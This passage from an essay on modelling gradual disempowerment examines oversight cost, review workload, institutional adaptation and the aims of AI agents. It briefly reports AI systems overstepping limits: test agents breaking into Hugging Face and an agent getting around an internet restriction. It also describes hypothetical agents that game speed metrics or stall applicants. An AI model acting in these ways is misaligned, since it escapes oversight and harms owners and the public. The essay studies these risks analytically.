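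A single contest can't distinguish the two forms, because a ratio form with an exponent of about 4.5 also gives 73% for efforts of 1.0 and 0.8. Distinguishing them requires contests at different scales, such as several years of AI development in which all budgets grew roughly in proportion. If a developer that outspent its rival by a quarter led about as often at the end as at the beginning, this would support the ratio form, whereas if its lead became nearly certain, this would support the difference form.

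Such data are hard to get. Jia and colleagues warn that researchers seldom observe effort directly and have to use stand-ins such as spending. They also warn that the common forms are practically impossible to tell apart in existing data. Hwang (2009) built a function that includes both forms as limiting cases and estimated it on battles from seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War, but estimates from battles may not apply to developers' spending.

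Without data, the modeller can still ask which mechanism fits. According to Jia and colleagues, a patent race in which spending raises the chance of being first reduces to the ratio form if the exponent is at most 1 and the future is barely discounted. This is a decent reason to use $m=1$ for a race between developers, but it does not support $m=5$, which needs its own justification. Hirshleifer thinks the difference form suits conflicts with refuges and imperfect information, where the loser keeps something. Long contracts that tie customers to a weaker supplier might count as a refuge. Without better evidence, the choice is Type U.

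After choosing a form, the modeller still has to say what the 56% refers to. *Rent seeking incentives in share contests* (Dickson et al., 2018) distinguishes a chance of winning the whole prize from a certain share of it, and the 56% could be either. The average is the same, but the difference matters to the planning office. If the suppliers share the market, a city that regrets its choice can always switch to the one that kept its oversight, whereas if a single supplier wins the whole market, the one that kept its oversight is gone in 56% of runs.

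### Speed or end point

Competition may only make delegation happen sooner, or it may also change how much people end up delegating. Huang and Vishnoi's model of a person who delegates tasks can represent both possibilities. If competition only makes people adjust their habits faster, it should be modeled as a change in $\kappa$, which does not move the two stable outcomes.

Speed can still determine which of the two end points a person reaches. In their example, with $\kappa=3$, a person who starts at skill 0.4 and delegates 30% of tasks ends up with no skill. With $\kappa=0.1$, the same person is still delegating just over 30% when their skill passes the machine's 0.5, and from then on they delegate less and keep improving. A modeller can't assume that a speed parameter doesn't affect the outcome just because it doesn't appear in the formula for the end points.

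If competition rewards delegation regardless of quality, for example because customers want instant answers, the modeller can add a constant pressure $q$ to the rule:

$$\dot p = \kappa\, p(1-p)\,[(1-\theta)^2 - (1-\theta_a)^2 + q]$$

When $\theta_a=0.5$ and $q$ exceeds 0.25, the bracket is positive at every level of skill. Even a perfect worker then delegates more and more, so the outcome with full skill is no longer stable. Below 0.25, both outcomes are stable. The result therefore depends on the size of the competitive pressure, which a modeller leaves out by recording only whether competition is present. Evidence about $q$ could come from offices that delegated work even though their own staff still made fewer mistakes than the AI.

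### Whether developers slow down

OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both paused some training in 2026, which contradicts the assumption in many models that no developer ever slows down. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused training aimed at deployment for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models after an agent got around an internet restriction, and Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after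 internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped a planned release.

Developers have also called for a joint slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, coordinate the pace of progress and seek global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. But Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators, and Altman promised to match only that commitment. Ten days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5.

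Anthropic used to promise to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February it dropped this promise and said it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

This new rule closely resembles the public-information case in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the leading team's safety is its lead divided by its enmity. A developer that slows down only when it is well ahead is therefore a credible alternative, supported by both a published policy and a worked-out model. A developer that stops for a few weeks after an accident of its own is also a credible alternative. Coordinated pacing has much less support because it has only been proposed so far. A modeller could include it as Type U to see what it would achieve, but should not present it as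 something developers already do.

The assumption that nobody slows down can be a defensible simplification. If developers paused for two weeks every year, they would lose about nine months over twenty years, which would not change most conclusions about year twenty. Musgrave calls this a negligibility assumption. Nine months could still matter near a tipping point.

All of this evidence concerns companies that build AI systems. A pause in training does not stop people using systems already on sale, so the planning office would go on approving applications throughout. The pauses of 2026 provide almost no evidence about whether cities and firms ever slow their own delegation while their rivals continue theirs.

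## Assumptions about the cost of oversight

In the contest between two developers, the result depended on whether oversight took a fifth of the budget or a fixed amount. Anyone modelling delegation has to make the same choice. Competition determines how tempting it is for an organisation to skip review, but how much it saves by doing so depends on which form the cost takes.

### Five forms of the cost

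Suppose a reviewer needs six minutes to check one AI output. The hours of review per day then depend on the form of the cost:

| Form of the cost | 1,000 outputs a day | 10,000 outputs a day |
|---|---|---|
| Flat: six minutes each, all reviewed | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of output: six minutes each, 5% reviewed | 5 | 50 |
| Fixed: 40 hours for staff and systems, plus the 5% sample | 45 | 90 |
| Rising: all reviewed, 10% more time per output each year, after twenty years | 673 | 6,727 |
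| Falling: all reviewed, 10% less time per output each year, after twenty years | 12 | 122 |

A flat cost suits work in which somebody has to read each case separately, such as building applications. A share suits work in which reviewers mainly want to know how often the system goes wrong. But the 5% is a decision about how many cases to review, and each review still takes six minutes. Modellers should set coverage and time per review separately, because otherwise they can't represent an office that reviews more cases when each review takes less time.

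A modeller might assume a fixed cost because an organisation needs logs, software and trained staff before it can review anything. This favours large organisations, which can spread the cost over more outputs. In the table, oversight takes the small organisation 2.7 minutes per output and the large one about half a minute. Nobody appears to have measured this advantage for AI oversight, so a modeller who includes it has to vary its size.

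Review may take longer over time because outputs get harder to judge or reviewers lose their skills. It may also get quicker because AI systems summarise the work and point out likely errors. Both trends are plausible over twenty years, and they differ by a factor of 55 in the table, so the choice is Type U (uncertain).

### When an organisation stops reviewing

The shape of the cost curve can determine whether there is any oversight. Suppose that reviewing all 10,000 outputs takes 1,000 hours and saves 600 hours by preventing errors. If the time spent and the time saved are both proportional to the share reviewed, reviewing any share takes more time than it saves, so the organisation reviews nothing.

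The cost could instead rise with the square of the share $s$ of outputs reviewed, because the first reviews use spare time and the last ones need overtime. Full review still costs 1,000 hours, but the net benefit, $600s - 1000s^2$, is highest at $s = 0.3$. The organisation therefore reviews 30% of its outputs and gains 90 hours a day. The first few reviews add almost nothing to the cost, so a modeller who chooses this form is assuming that an organisation never stops reviewing completely while review has any benefit.

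When the fixed 40 hours are added, small organisations again stop reviewing. One with 1,000 outputs would gain only 9 hours a day from review before the 40 are subtracted. The large organisation still gains 50 hours a day after the subtraction, so it keeps reviewing.

Both shapes appear in *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026), which is about finding the least oversight with which a chain of AI systems can meet a quality target. The main principle uses a squared cost, so doubling the review effort on a task quadruples its cost. A later part of the paper instead counts each reviewed item as one unit against a budget. Azevedo defends the squared cost as realistic and as the standard assumption in resource allocation. But standard use is not evidence that the assumption is accurate, and the example above shows how much the choice can matter.

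Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, combine a fixed cost with costs that rise with the square of effort. Their supervisor switches a project between an autonomous AI system and a human who works with AI assistance. In their simulation, human control costs 3.25 per unit of time regardless of effort, plus up to 0.75 for the work and up to 1.25 for checking, depending on effort. Each handoff costs another 0.20. The fixed cost applies to time under human control, so it doesn't favour large firms.

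They also assume that one AI error makes further errors more likely, and that checking weakens this effect. The table shows the share of time under human control when the project starts with the AI system in charge:

| How strongly errors trigger more errors | Fixed cost × 0.75 | Baseline cost | Fixed cost × 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of baseline | 2.4% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Baseline | 76.0% | 46.4% | 13.7% |
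| 1.5 times baseline | 86.5% | 73.6% | 64.0% |

At baseline, a moderate change in the cost of oversight moves the project from mostly human control to mostly AI control. When errors rarely trigger others, cost hardly matters because the supervisor leaves the AI system alone anyway. A modeller who tested only that case would conclude that oversight cost is unimportant, so cost and the chance that errors trigger others need to be varied together. These figures come from a synthetic project and reflect the model's sensitivity to its assumptions, not how much oversight real organisations will keep.

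### What sampling assumes about errors

Sampling saves time because it leaves most outputs, and therefore most errors, unchecked. If 1% of 10,000 outputs are wrong, a 5% sample contains about five of the 100 errors, and the other 95 are released uncorrected. Comparing 50 hours of sampling with 1,000 hours of full review is therefore fair only if somebody acts on the errors found in the sample, for example by stopping the system and correcting the rest of its work.

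Azevedo gives a formula for the share of outputs that reviewers must check if they only correct what they see:

$$\text{share reviewed} \ge \frac{p_{\min}-\sigma}{(1-\sigma)\,c}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the share of outputs the AI system gets right, $p_{\min}$ is the quality target and $c$ is the share of errors that a reviewer catches. In one example, the system gets 55% right, the target is 80% and reviewers catch 65% of errors, so they must check at least 85% of outputs to meet the target. That would take about 855 hours in the six-minute example. Checking a 5% sample would raise quality from 55% to only 56.5%, and would be enough to meet the target only if the system got about 79.3% right before review.

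The formula assumes that the catch rate stays the same however busy the reviewers are. If it fell from 65% to 55%, even reviewing every output would not reach the target. A model that holds the catch rate constant as the workload grows may therefore overstate what the added hours of review achieve.

Review can also hide how weak the system is. In another example, the system gets 67% right and review raises this to 90%. A manager who sees only the 90% might drop review because it seems unnecessary, and accuracy would fall back to 67%. Azevedo recommends recording results both before and after correction.

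The formula's assumption that errors are independent also affects sampling. Suppose reviewers check 500 outputs by reading 50 complete sessions of ten outputs each, and 1% of all outputs are wrong. If errors are scattered at random, the chance of finding none is below 1%. If errors fill whole sessions because the system misread an instruction at the start, the chance is about 61%. The review takes 50 hours in both cases. Checking outputs from 500 separate sessions would solve the problem, but a reviewer may have to read a whole session to judge one output, in which case each check would take much longer than six minutes.

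Some evidence suggests that errors cluster. Yan and colleagues analysed records of coding agents and of agents working through a benchmark. In both sets, predictive models that used earlier incidents predicted later ones better than models that didn't. Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and the coding test contained only 52 incidents. This evidence justifies including clustering as an option, but not assuming a particular strength.

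### When the cost is lost skill

Huang and Vishnoi do not count the time or effort of review in their model, and they leave verification to future work. In the model, people lose skill when they delegate. This matters for oversight because a reviewer who can no longer do the work will probably take longer to check it or catch fewer errors.

The model has two long-run outcomes, and anyone who starts out delegating more than a critical share of tasks reaches the one with no skill. The critical share is lower for less skilled people, so even modest delegation can leave a beginner with no skill. It also falls as the AI system improves. Huang and Vishnoi prove that, for any starting point strictly between the extremes, a sufficiently capable AI system puts the person exactly at the critical share, and a better one puts them above it.

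One possible extension adds a cost $\lambda$ to delegated work, to represent self-control or rules that make unnecessary delegation harder. This cost enters the delegation rule in the same place as the competitive pressure $q$, but with the opposite sign.

A modeller could use the same term for compulsory review. In the earlier example, a person with a skill of 0.4 delegates 30% of tasks to a machine with a skill of 0.5 and eventually loses all skill. With $\lambda = 0.11$, the machine is only as attractive as one with a skill of 0.4, because $(1-0.5)^2 + 0.11 = (1-0.4)^2$. The critical share for this person is now about 43%, and they delegate less than that, so they end up with full skill.

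A higher oversight cost therefore protects people in this model, but drives them out in the models with optional review. The effect depends on whether anyone can delegate without paying for review, so a modeller who varies the cost has to say which case applies.

Huang and Vishnoi's eight robustness checks have different kinds of support. Uneven AI performance reduces exactly to the main model with an adjusted machine skill, so it is redundant by the standard used for specification spaces. Huang and Vishnoi analyse misjudged AI skill mathematically. They combine partial analysis with simulations for other error formulas, learning from the AI system, and an AI system that improves over time. They list only simulations in support of the checks on random variation in delegation, several skills, and AI performance that depends on the user's skill.

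Learning from the AI system is the closest of the eight to a reviewer's situation, since reviewers study its outputs. If $\beta$ is the strength of this learning, a person who delegates everything keeps a skill of

$$\frac{\beta\theta_a}{\beta+\Delta}$$

which is about 0.17 with $\beta = 1$, $\Delta = 2$ and $\theta_a = 0.5$. That is better than zero, but a planning office whose staff had fallen to this level might still be unable to take its decisions back.

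Huang and Vishnoi cite studies of writing, programming and mathematics in which people did better with AI assistance but afterwards retained less or did worse without it. These studies support the assumption that some skill is lost. They don't measure the rate of loss for professional reviewers over twenty years, so $\Delta$ needs a wide range of values.

### What the workload data support

Software companies keep the best records of review. Programmers submit each change as a pull request, which colleagues can check before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had risen to 2.09 times their earlier level. The total number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its earlier level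 and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

The company's standard of human review fell. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and human reviewers commented on 21%, down from about 39%. The other human reviews were approvals without comment.

Assuming each kind of review takes as long as before, we can roughly estimate from these figures how total human review time changed. It rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level if silent approvals take no time, and to about 2.4 times if they take as long as reviews with comments. Keeping the old standard would have required 3.1 times the earlier level. The data therefore count against a model in which organisations always review the same share of their output.

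He and colleagues did not measure hours of review, so their data can't show what the old standard would have cost. The only cost they report in dollars is spending on one AI coding tool, which rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to approval and merging, and received about 9% more human comments. This fits a modest rise in the cost of each review, but the 20% includes waiting time. The data are compatible with either a flat cost or a slowly rising one, and they cover less than a year of AI-driven growth, which is too short to establish what happens over twenty years.

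The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. Perhaps the missing human reviews would have caught little, perhaps AI review replaced them, or perhaps the damage takes longer to appear. He and colleagues warn that reversals miss many defects and don't measure how easy the code is to maintain. Their company had unlimited budgets for AI tools, so they regard its gains as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

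Wider data suggest that review doesn't decline everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public software projects from 224 organisations. Throughout the period, humans other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no signs of AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% before coding agents came into use to below 30%. Their rate was already low before the agents, so part of their difference from other contributors predates them.

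The burden of review depends on the quality of submissions as well as their number. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers and found that 25.9% considered low-effort AI-generated submissions from newcomers a major problem. Assuming a flat six minutes per output leaves out this burden if AI also makes it easier to submit bad work.

### Whether review by AI counts

At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with a human review fell. Whether oversight increased or decreased there depends on whether AI review counts as oversight.

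AI help with review doesn't necessarily reduce the work left for people. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studied software projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer. Human-written pull requests that Copilot reviewed were merged faster, but maintainers' overall workload rose, and bots submitted more and larger changes. If AI help cuts the time per review from six minutes to three while output triples, total review time rises by half.

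People also have to check the AI reviewer. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers reported checking whether AI comments on the pull requests they review are valid. A model in which review time per output falls should therefore set a minimum if humans stay involved. With a minimum of one minute per output, 10,000 outputs a day would still need about 167 hours of human review.

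If the target claim is about how many errors get through, AI review is another way to catch them and belongs in the same space, with its own cost and catch rate. If the claim is about people's influence, replacing human reviewers with AI ones changes the question to who controls the reviewers. An AI reviewer could carry residents' wishes into planning decisions if the residents' council can set its rules and overrule it. The earlier claim, that a city can't return its planning to its own staff within two years, is stricter still, because even an AI reviewer that caught every error at almost no cost would leave the city without planners.

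## Assumptions about how institutions adapt

The law partly determines whether the planning office keeps any human reviewers. A state could require its cities to employ trained planners, or repeal that requirement to save money, and over twenty years it could do both. A model that covers twenty years needs a rule for how lawmakers, regulators and voters respond as delegation spreads.

### Four forms of response

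Suppose a state regulator properly checks a share $R$ of the city's AI decisions. Let $D$ be the share of decisions the city delegates, and $H$ the visible harm, such as the number of wrongful refusals discovered each year. A subscript of 0 marks today's value, and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants.

| Form | Strength of regulation | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $R = R_0$ | Nobody revises the rules |
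| Tightening | $R = R_0 + a(H - H_0)$ | Visible harm leads voters and the press to demand action |
| Weakening | $R = R_0 - b(D - D_0)$ | Officials depend less on people's work and taxes, so they have less reason to protect them |
| Delayed or threshold | $R = R_0$ until $L$ years after $H$ reaches $H^*$, then a higher $R_1$ | Lawmakers act late, or only after a crisis |

Tightening and weakening can also both happen. Scandals might strengthen the regulator in the first few years, and the loss of leverage might weaken it later. A modeller who finds this plausible can put both terms in one formula and treat it as a fifth form.

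### What fixed institutions assume

Many models use the first form without discussing it. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users and AI developers adapt to each other over repeated interactions, but the regulator is not a player, and the modeller sets how strongly it punishes unsafe development. Fixing the regulator's behaviour is reasonable if the question is how users behave under given rules. In a model that covers twenty years, it implies that nothing that happens to people changes the rules, or that all the pressures on the rules cancel out.

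*The Human Utility Factor* (2026), which proposes a measure of welfare for governing AI, also holds its main parameters constant and lists this as a limitation. Automation changes labour's share of income, and rising inequality can cause political instability that slows further automation. A model without this feedback can't show unrest slowing delegation, whatever values the modeller gives its parameters.

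"Fixed" can also mean several things. Suppose a regulator's inspectors can check 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions that AI systems make each year. If the number of decisions grows to 50,000 and the budget stays the same, the share checked falls from 10% to 2%. Keeping the share at 10% would take five times as many inspectors. A modeller who holds $R$ constant is therefore assuming that the legislature keeps raising the budget, which is itself a change. The modeller has to say whether the wording of the law, the budget or the share checked stays fixed.

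Any of these may be close enough to the truth over two or three years to count as a negligibility assumption in Musgrave's sense, but using one over twenty years requires the same evidence as using any other form.

### Tightening needs someone to notice and someone to act

*Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) models regulators as players who adapt, and who regulate well only when they have a reason to. One possible reason is that governments reward good regulators, which produces some trustworthy AI as long as the systems aren't too risky for users. Another is that users trust AI systems only when the regulator is effective, which works if regulation doesn't cost too much. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds journalists and commentators, who can investigate both developers and regulators. A modeller who assumes that regulation will tighten should be able to say which of these groups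 creates the pressure in the case being modelled.

What people can see also matters for a claim about disempowerment. The planning office's decisions match residents' wishes more often after delegation than before, so residents have little to complain about while the city loses its planners. If $H$ counts wrongful refusals, the regulator in the tightening form will not respond unless someone also tracks how many trained planners the city still has.

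Institutions may respond to a hazard but not do enough. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that aviation, nuclear energy, medicine and finance all developed standards and regulators that manage their hazards. They take this as evidence that institutions can improve, but it leaves open whether the improvement will be adequate or come in time. Suppose a regulator's capacity grows by 5% a year and the number of AI decisions by 15%. After ten years, capacity is 63% higher, which a modeller who reported capacity alone would call adaptation, but the share of decisions the regulator checks has fallen to 40% of its starting level.

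### Late responses

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) gives two reasons to expect lawmakers to act late. The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology is easy to change while it is new, but people don't learn its effects until it has become hard to change. The pacing problem is that legal institutions generally adapt more slowly than technology develops.

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which is about AI in robots and other machines, splits the delay into three parts: the time until anyone observes a problem, the time until institutions respond, and the time until help reaches the people who lose out. Each part can be measured separately, so a modeller can estimate $L$ rather than guess it. Suppose a city's planning staff shrinks by 15% a year. If it takes two years to notice, three to pass a law and four to fund new posts, 23% of the original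 staff are left when the money arrives. With a total delay of two years, 72% would be left. The delay therefore matters most when the loss is hard to reverse.

A regulator with a response threshold never responds to harms that stay below it, whereas a delay alone only postpones each response by a few years. For example, a city that loses one planner a year may never trigger a response under a threshold.

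Modellers also have to separate the response they would like from the one they expect. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) finds that a good rule for regulating firms that take too many risks with an irreversible technology is to cap its development and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. But the paper acknowledges that policymakers may not act even when action is warranted. Modellers can include the rule in a specification space to show what good regulation would achieve, but they would need evidence that legislatures behave this way before treating it as a forecast.

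### Concessions under threat

Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) is the best-known formal account of why powerful people give up power. They argue that elites in nineteenth-century Europe extended the vote to prevent revolution. When the British prime minister Earl Grey introduced electoral reform in 1831, he said its principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

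What needs explaining is why the elite didn't simply pay people off. In the model, the poor can threaten revolution only in some years, and the elite has no reason to keep paying once the threat has passed. Suppose a poor person receives 50 a year with no redistribution, 70 with full redistribution and 62.5 after a revolution, which destroys some of the wealth. Each year's income counts for 90% as much as the previous year's. If the elite pays 70 in years with a threat and 50 otherwise, and a threat arises in a share $q$ of years, a poor person who is threatening revolution now can expect a weighted average of

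$$0.1 \times 70 + 0.9 \times (50 + 20q) = 52 + 18q$$

This is at least 62.5 only if $q$ is at least 58%. When threats are rarer, temporary payments can't prevent a revolution, but extending the vote can, because it secures the 70 permanently. Frequent threats therefore make this extension less likely. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party of the time, built a welfare state first, while Britain and France extended the vote.

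In a model of AI delegation, "people lose their leverage" can mean two assumptions with opposite effects. AI-assisted policing might make unrest rarer without ruling it out. Then $q$ falls, and the elite has to offer lasting rights when unrest breaks out. Or AI might make revolution less rewarding, for example because the economy runs on systems that only the elite can operate. If people would get less than 50 after a revolution, they have no credible threat, and the elite doesn't have to offer them anything.

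The history fits the threshold form better than smooth tightening. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, but in the 1850s the House of Commons was largely hostile to reform because it saw no need for change. The threat can also come from abroad. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* points out that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany. A model of one city should therefore perhaps count disasters in other cities as visible harm.

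The model is less useful for testing whether institutions weaken, because it assumes that nobody can take the vote away. Acemoglu and Robinson defend this assumption by arguing that it is hard to exclude people once they have the vote and parties have formed. But their historical account includes France, where restrictions in 1850 took the vote from 2.8 million men, a year after the country introduced universal male suffrage. They also accept that changing values, competition within the elite and pressure from the middle class probably helped extend the vote, especially to women. Their theory explains who gets to vote, which is a different question from how many AI decisions a regulator checks.

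### Governments that don't need their citizens

Support for the weakening form comes mostly from oil-rich countries. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing the use of AI systems, compares a future government funded by AI taxes with states funded by oil. Neither needs its citizens' labour for revenue, so neither has much incentive to look after them. The paper therefore urges governments to pass the tax before they lose that incentive. But the tax itself could start the problem, since it would give a government income that doesn't come from its citizens' work.

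In a review of research on oil, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross (2015) finds strong evidence that oil wealth makes authoritarian governments last longer. No country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico became a lasting democracy between 1960 and 2008. The usual explanation is that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low and buy off opponents, and that people who pay little tax demand less from their rulers. A field experiment with 1,863 Indonesian villagers supports the link between taxes and demands on rulers. Villagers monitored officials more in the version with taxation, but not in the version with a windfall.

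How far this carries over depends on the country. Ross reports that some studies find oil makes existing democracies more stable, some find no such effect, and others find that it stabilises rich democracies with strong institutions and undermines poorer ones with weak institutions. So the evidence for weakening is much stronger for an autocracy than for a city in a rich democracy. The closest parallel to the planning office comes from seven local studies, including two from the United States, in which windfalls tended to keep elected officials in office longer. Ross says that whether this means less accountability is partly a matter of interpretation.

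Two details of the oil research affect how a modeller should write the weakening form. First, long periods of high oil income seem to protect autocrats, while short-term changes make little difference. By analogy, $R$ should depend on the average of $D$ over several years rather than on its current value. Second, the effect depends on who receives the money. Between 1960 and 1979, countries with and without oil were equally likely to become democratic. After 1979, those without oil were almost three times as likely to do so. Ross attributes the change to developing countries nationalising their oil industries, which gave the revenue to their rulers. If private companies keep most of the income from AI, governments may keep needing their citizens' taxes for a long time.

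The causes are also disputed. The political scientist Victor Menaldo argues that bad institutions come first and lead countries to rely on resources, and that resources can even help build capable, democratic states. If he is right, a country with good institutions has less to fear from this mechanism.

Citizens can lose influence without becoming poor. *Position* describes most citizens of Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela as living in abject poverty, whereas Ross thinks oil has made Saudi Arabia far richer than it would otherwise be. A government that doesn't need its citizens may still pay them generously, and a modeller who measured institutional decline by falling incomes would miss this case.

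### A model in which capacity can only fall

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, by Subramanyam Sahoo, contains an explicit equation for institutional decline. It tracks people's capacity $C$ to contest and change AI recommendations from one year to the next:

$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,(1 - \delta D_t - \alpha u_t)$$

Here $D_t$ is the share of decisions delegated, and $u_t$ is 1 in years when people don't use their capacity and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets $\delta$ to 0.08 and $\alpha$ to 0.09, so with full delegation and no use, capacity falls by 17% a year. As capacity falls, institutions delegate more. Sahoo treats the loss as irreversible once capacity drops below a threshold, because rebuilding expertise would have to compete for money with crisis response and the AI systems.

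In the equation, $C$ can fall or stay constant but never rise. Sahoo varies $\delta$ from 0.03 to 0.15 and $\alpha$ from 0.02 to 0.15, and the loss always becomes irreversible, after 8 to 50 years. He calls this endpoint robust, but it follows from the equation having only loss terms, which his sensitivity test leaves unchanged.

A fair test would add a term for rebuilding. If 1 stands for the initial capacity and institutions restore a share $\rho$ of what is missing each year, the equation becomes

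$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,(1 - \delta D_t - \alpha u_t) + \rho\,(1 - C_t)$$

With the full loss of 17% a year and $\rho = 0.05$, capacity settles at 0.05/0.22, or about 23% of its initial level, instead of falling to zero. Whether that is enough to take decisions back depends on the threshold. Sahoo's argument that institutions won't pay for rebuilding is a reason to include $\rho = 0$ in the space, but not to leave out every other value.

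In Sahoo's model, formal channels for challenging AI decisions, together with minimum levels of attention to important problems, delay the point of no return from about 18 years to about 25. A larger package, with protected budgets and compulsory human deliberation, leads to recovery, although the equation as printed has no term that could produce a recovery. Sahoo introduces these remedies from outside the model. No voter or official in it reacts to falling capacity by demanding them, so the model doesn't test a corrective response.

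The empirical support is also weak. Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from 86% to 52% of total federal spending. These figures can't all be right, because $150 billion is 86% of about $174 billion, and the federal government spends trillions. Even correct figures would describe only one country's budget after a financial crisis, mostly before anyone delegated much to AI.

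### The policy record of 2025 and 2026

Recent policy provides some evidence for each form. Illinois has mandated independent audits starting in 2028. The European Union has gained powers to enforce its AI Act but has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026).

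The audits and enforcement powers look like tightening, the postponement looks like weakening, and the late starting dates suggest a delay. The accord creates no legal duty, so it is compatible with no change. But $R$ measures the checks a regulator carries out, and nobody can yet observe how strictly anyone will enforce duties that haven't started.

The postponement would be evidence for the weakening form only if lawmakers had acted because they now depend less on citizens. Pressure from companies or unfinished technical standards could also have caused it. People still do most of the work and pay most of the taxes, so the mechanism behind weakening has had little chance to operate. A record of steady tightening therefore wouldn't refute the weakening form.

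The differences between the forms are also small at first. Suppose the regulator checks 10% of decisions today, the city delegates 30%, and $b$ is 0.1. If delegation rises to 36% in two years, the weakening form predicts that the regulator will check 9.4%, a change nobody would notice. With full delegation, the regulator would check 3%. The threshold form predicts no change until harm reaches the threshold. The accord covers companies that build AI systems, so it has little bearing on what a city may do with them.

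The choice of form is therefore Type U (uncertain). Each form has a mechanism and some evidence behind it, and different forms can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the city can take its decisions back.

### Starting every form from the same place

Comparing the forms is fair only if they all start from the same institutional strength today and differ only in what happens next. Each formula in the first table therefore gives $R_0$ at today's levels of delegation and harm, provided that harm hasn't already reached the threshold.

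It is easy to break the rule by accident. A modeller might write the weakening form as $R = R_0(1-D)$, which looks natural because regulation disappears as delegation becomes complete. But if the city already delegates 30% of decisions and the regulator checks 10%, this formula starts at 7%. If the city then loses control, the cause may be the weaker start rather than any later weakening. Dividing by today's value solves the problem:

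$$R = R_0\,\frac{1-D}{1-D_0}$$

This starts at 10% and still reaches zero with full delegation. The rebuilding term added to Sahoo's equation also passes, because it is zero while capacity is at its initial level.

Often nobody knows today's strength exactly. If the regulator might check anywhere between 5% and 15% of decisions, the modeller should treat the starting strength as a separate choice and run every form from the same set of starting values. Giving the tightening form 15% and the weakening form 5% would bias the comparison toward the expected answer.

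The forms may differ in how fast $R$ changes from today, but each must fit the recent past. For example, a tightening form with a very large $a$ implies that the regulator's checks already rose sharply after the incidents of 2026. If the regulator's records show no such rise, the modeller should lower $a$ or add a delay.

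## Assumptions about what AI agents aim at

How much a regulator's checks matter depends on what the AI system would do without them. A system can be misaligned with the city that runs it, with the city's residents, or with both, and each case gives the city a different reason to delegate. Modellers often just call the system "aligned" or "misaligned", which doesn't distinguish these cases.

### Five options

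Call the organisation that deploys an AI agent its owner. For the planning office, this is the city.

| What the agent aims at | Example | Who bears the loss | Effect on delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner wants | It decides applications as the city would | Nobody, apart from honest mistakes | Grows as the system improves |
| The owner's gain at others' expense | It stalls applicants who are unlikely to appeal, which saves the city money | Applicants | Grows, because the city profits |
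| Something else, and the owner notices | It rushes decisions to score well on speed, and the city pays for the appeals | The city | Slows |
| Something else, and nobody notices | The same, but the appeals come years later | The city, residents or both | Doesn't slow until someone finds out |
| Whatever sells | Suppliers copy the best-selling system | Whoever the buyers overlook | Careful owners may lose ground to others |

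The second agent is aligned with its operator but not with society. Pinter's *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) credits this distinction to Korinek and Balwit. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of AI developers releasing models that make cyberattacks easier. Victims and institutions bear most of the costs of these attacks, not the developers or their users.

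Economists call the losses in the third row agency costs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the classic components: the owner's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on reassuring the owner, and the loss that remains because the agent still decides differently than the owner would. None of them covers harm to applicants, who never agreed to the delegation.

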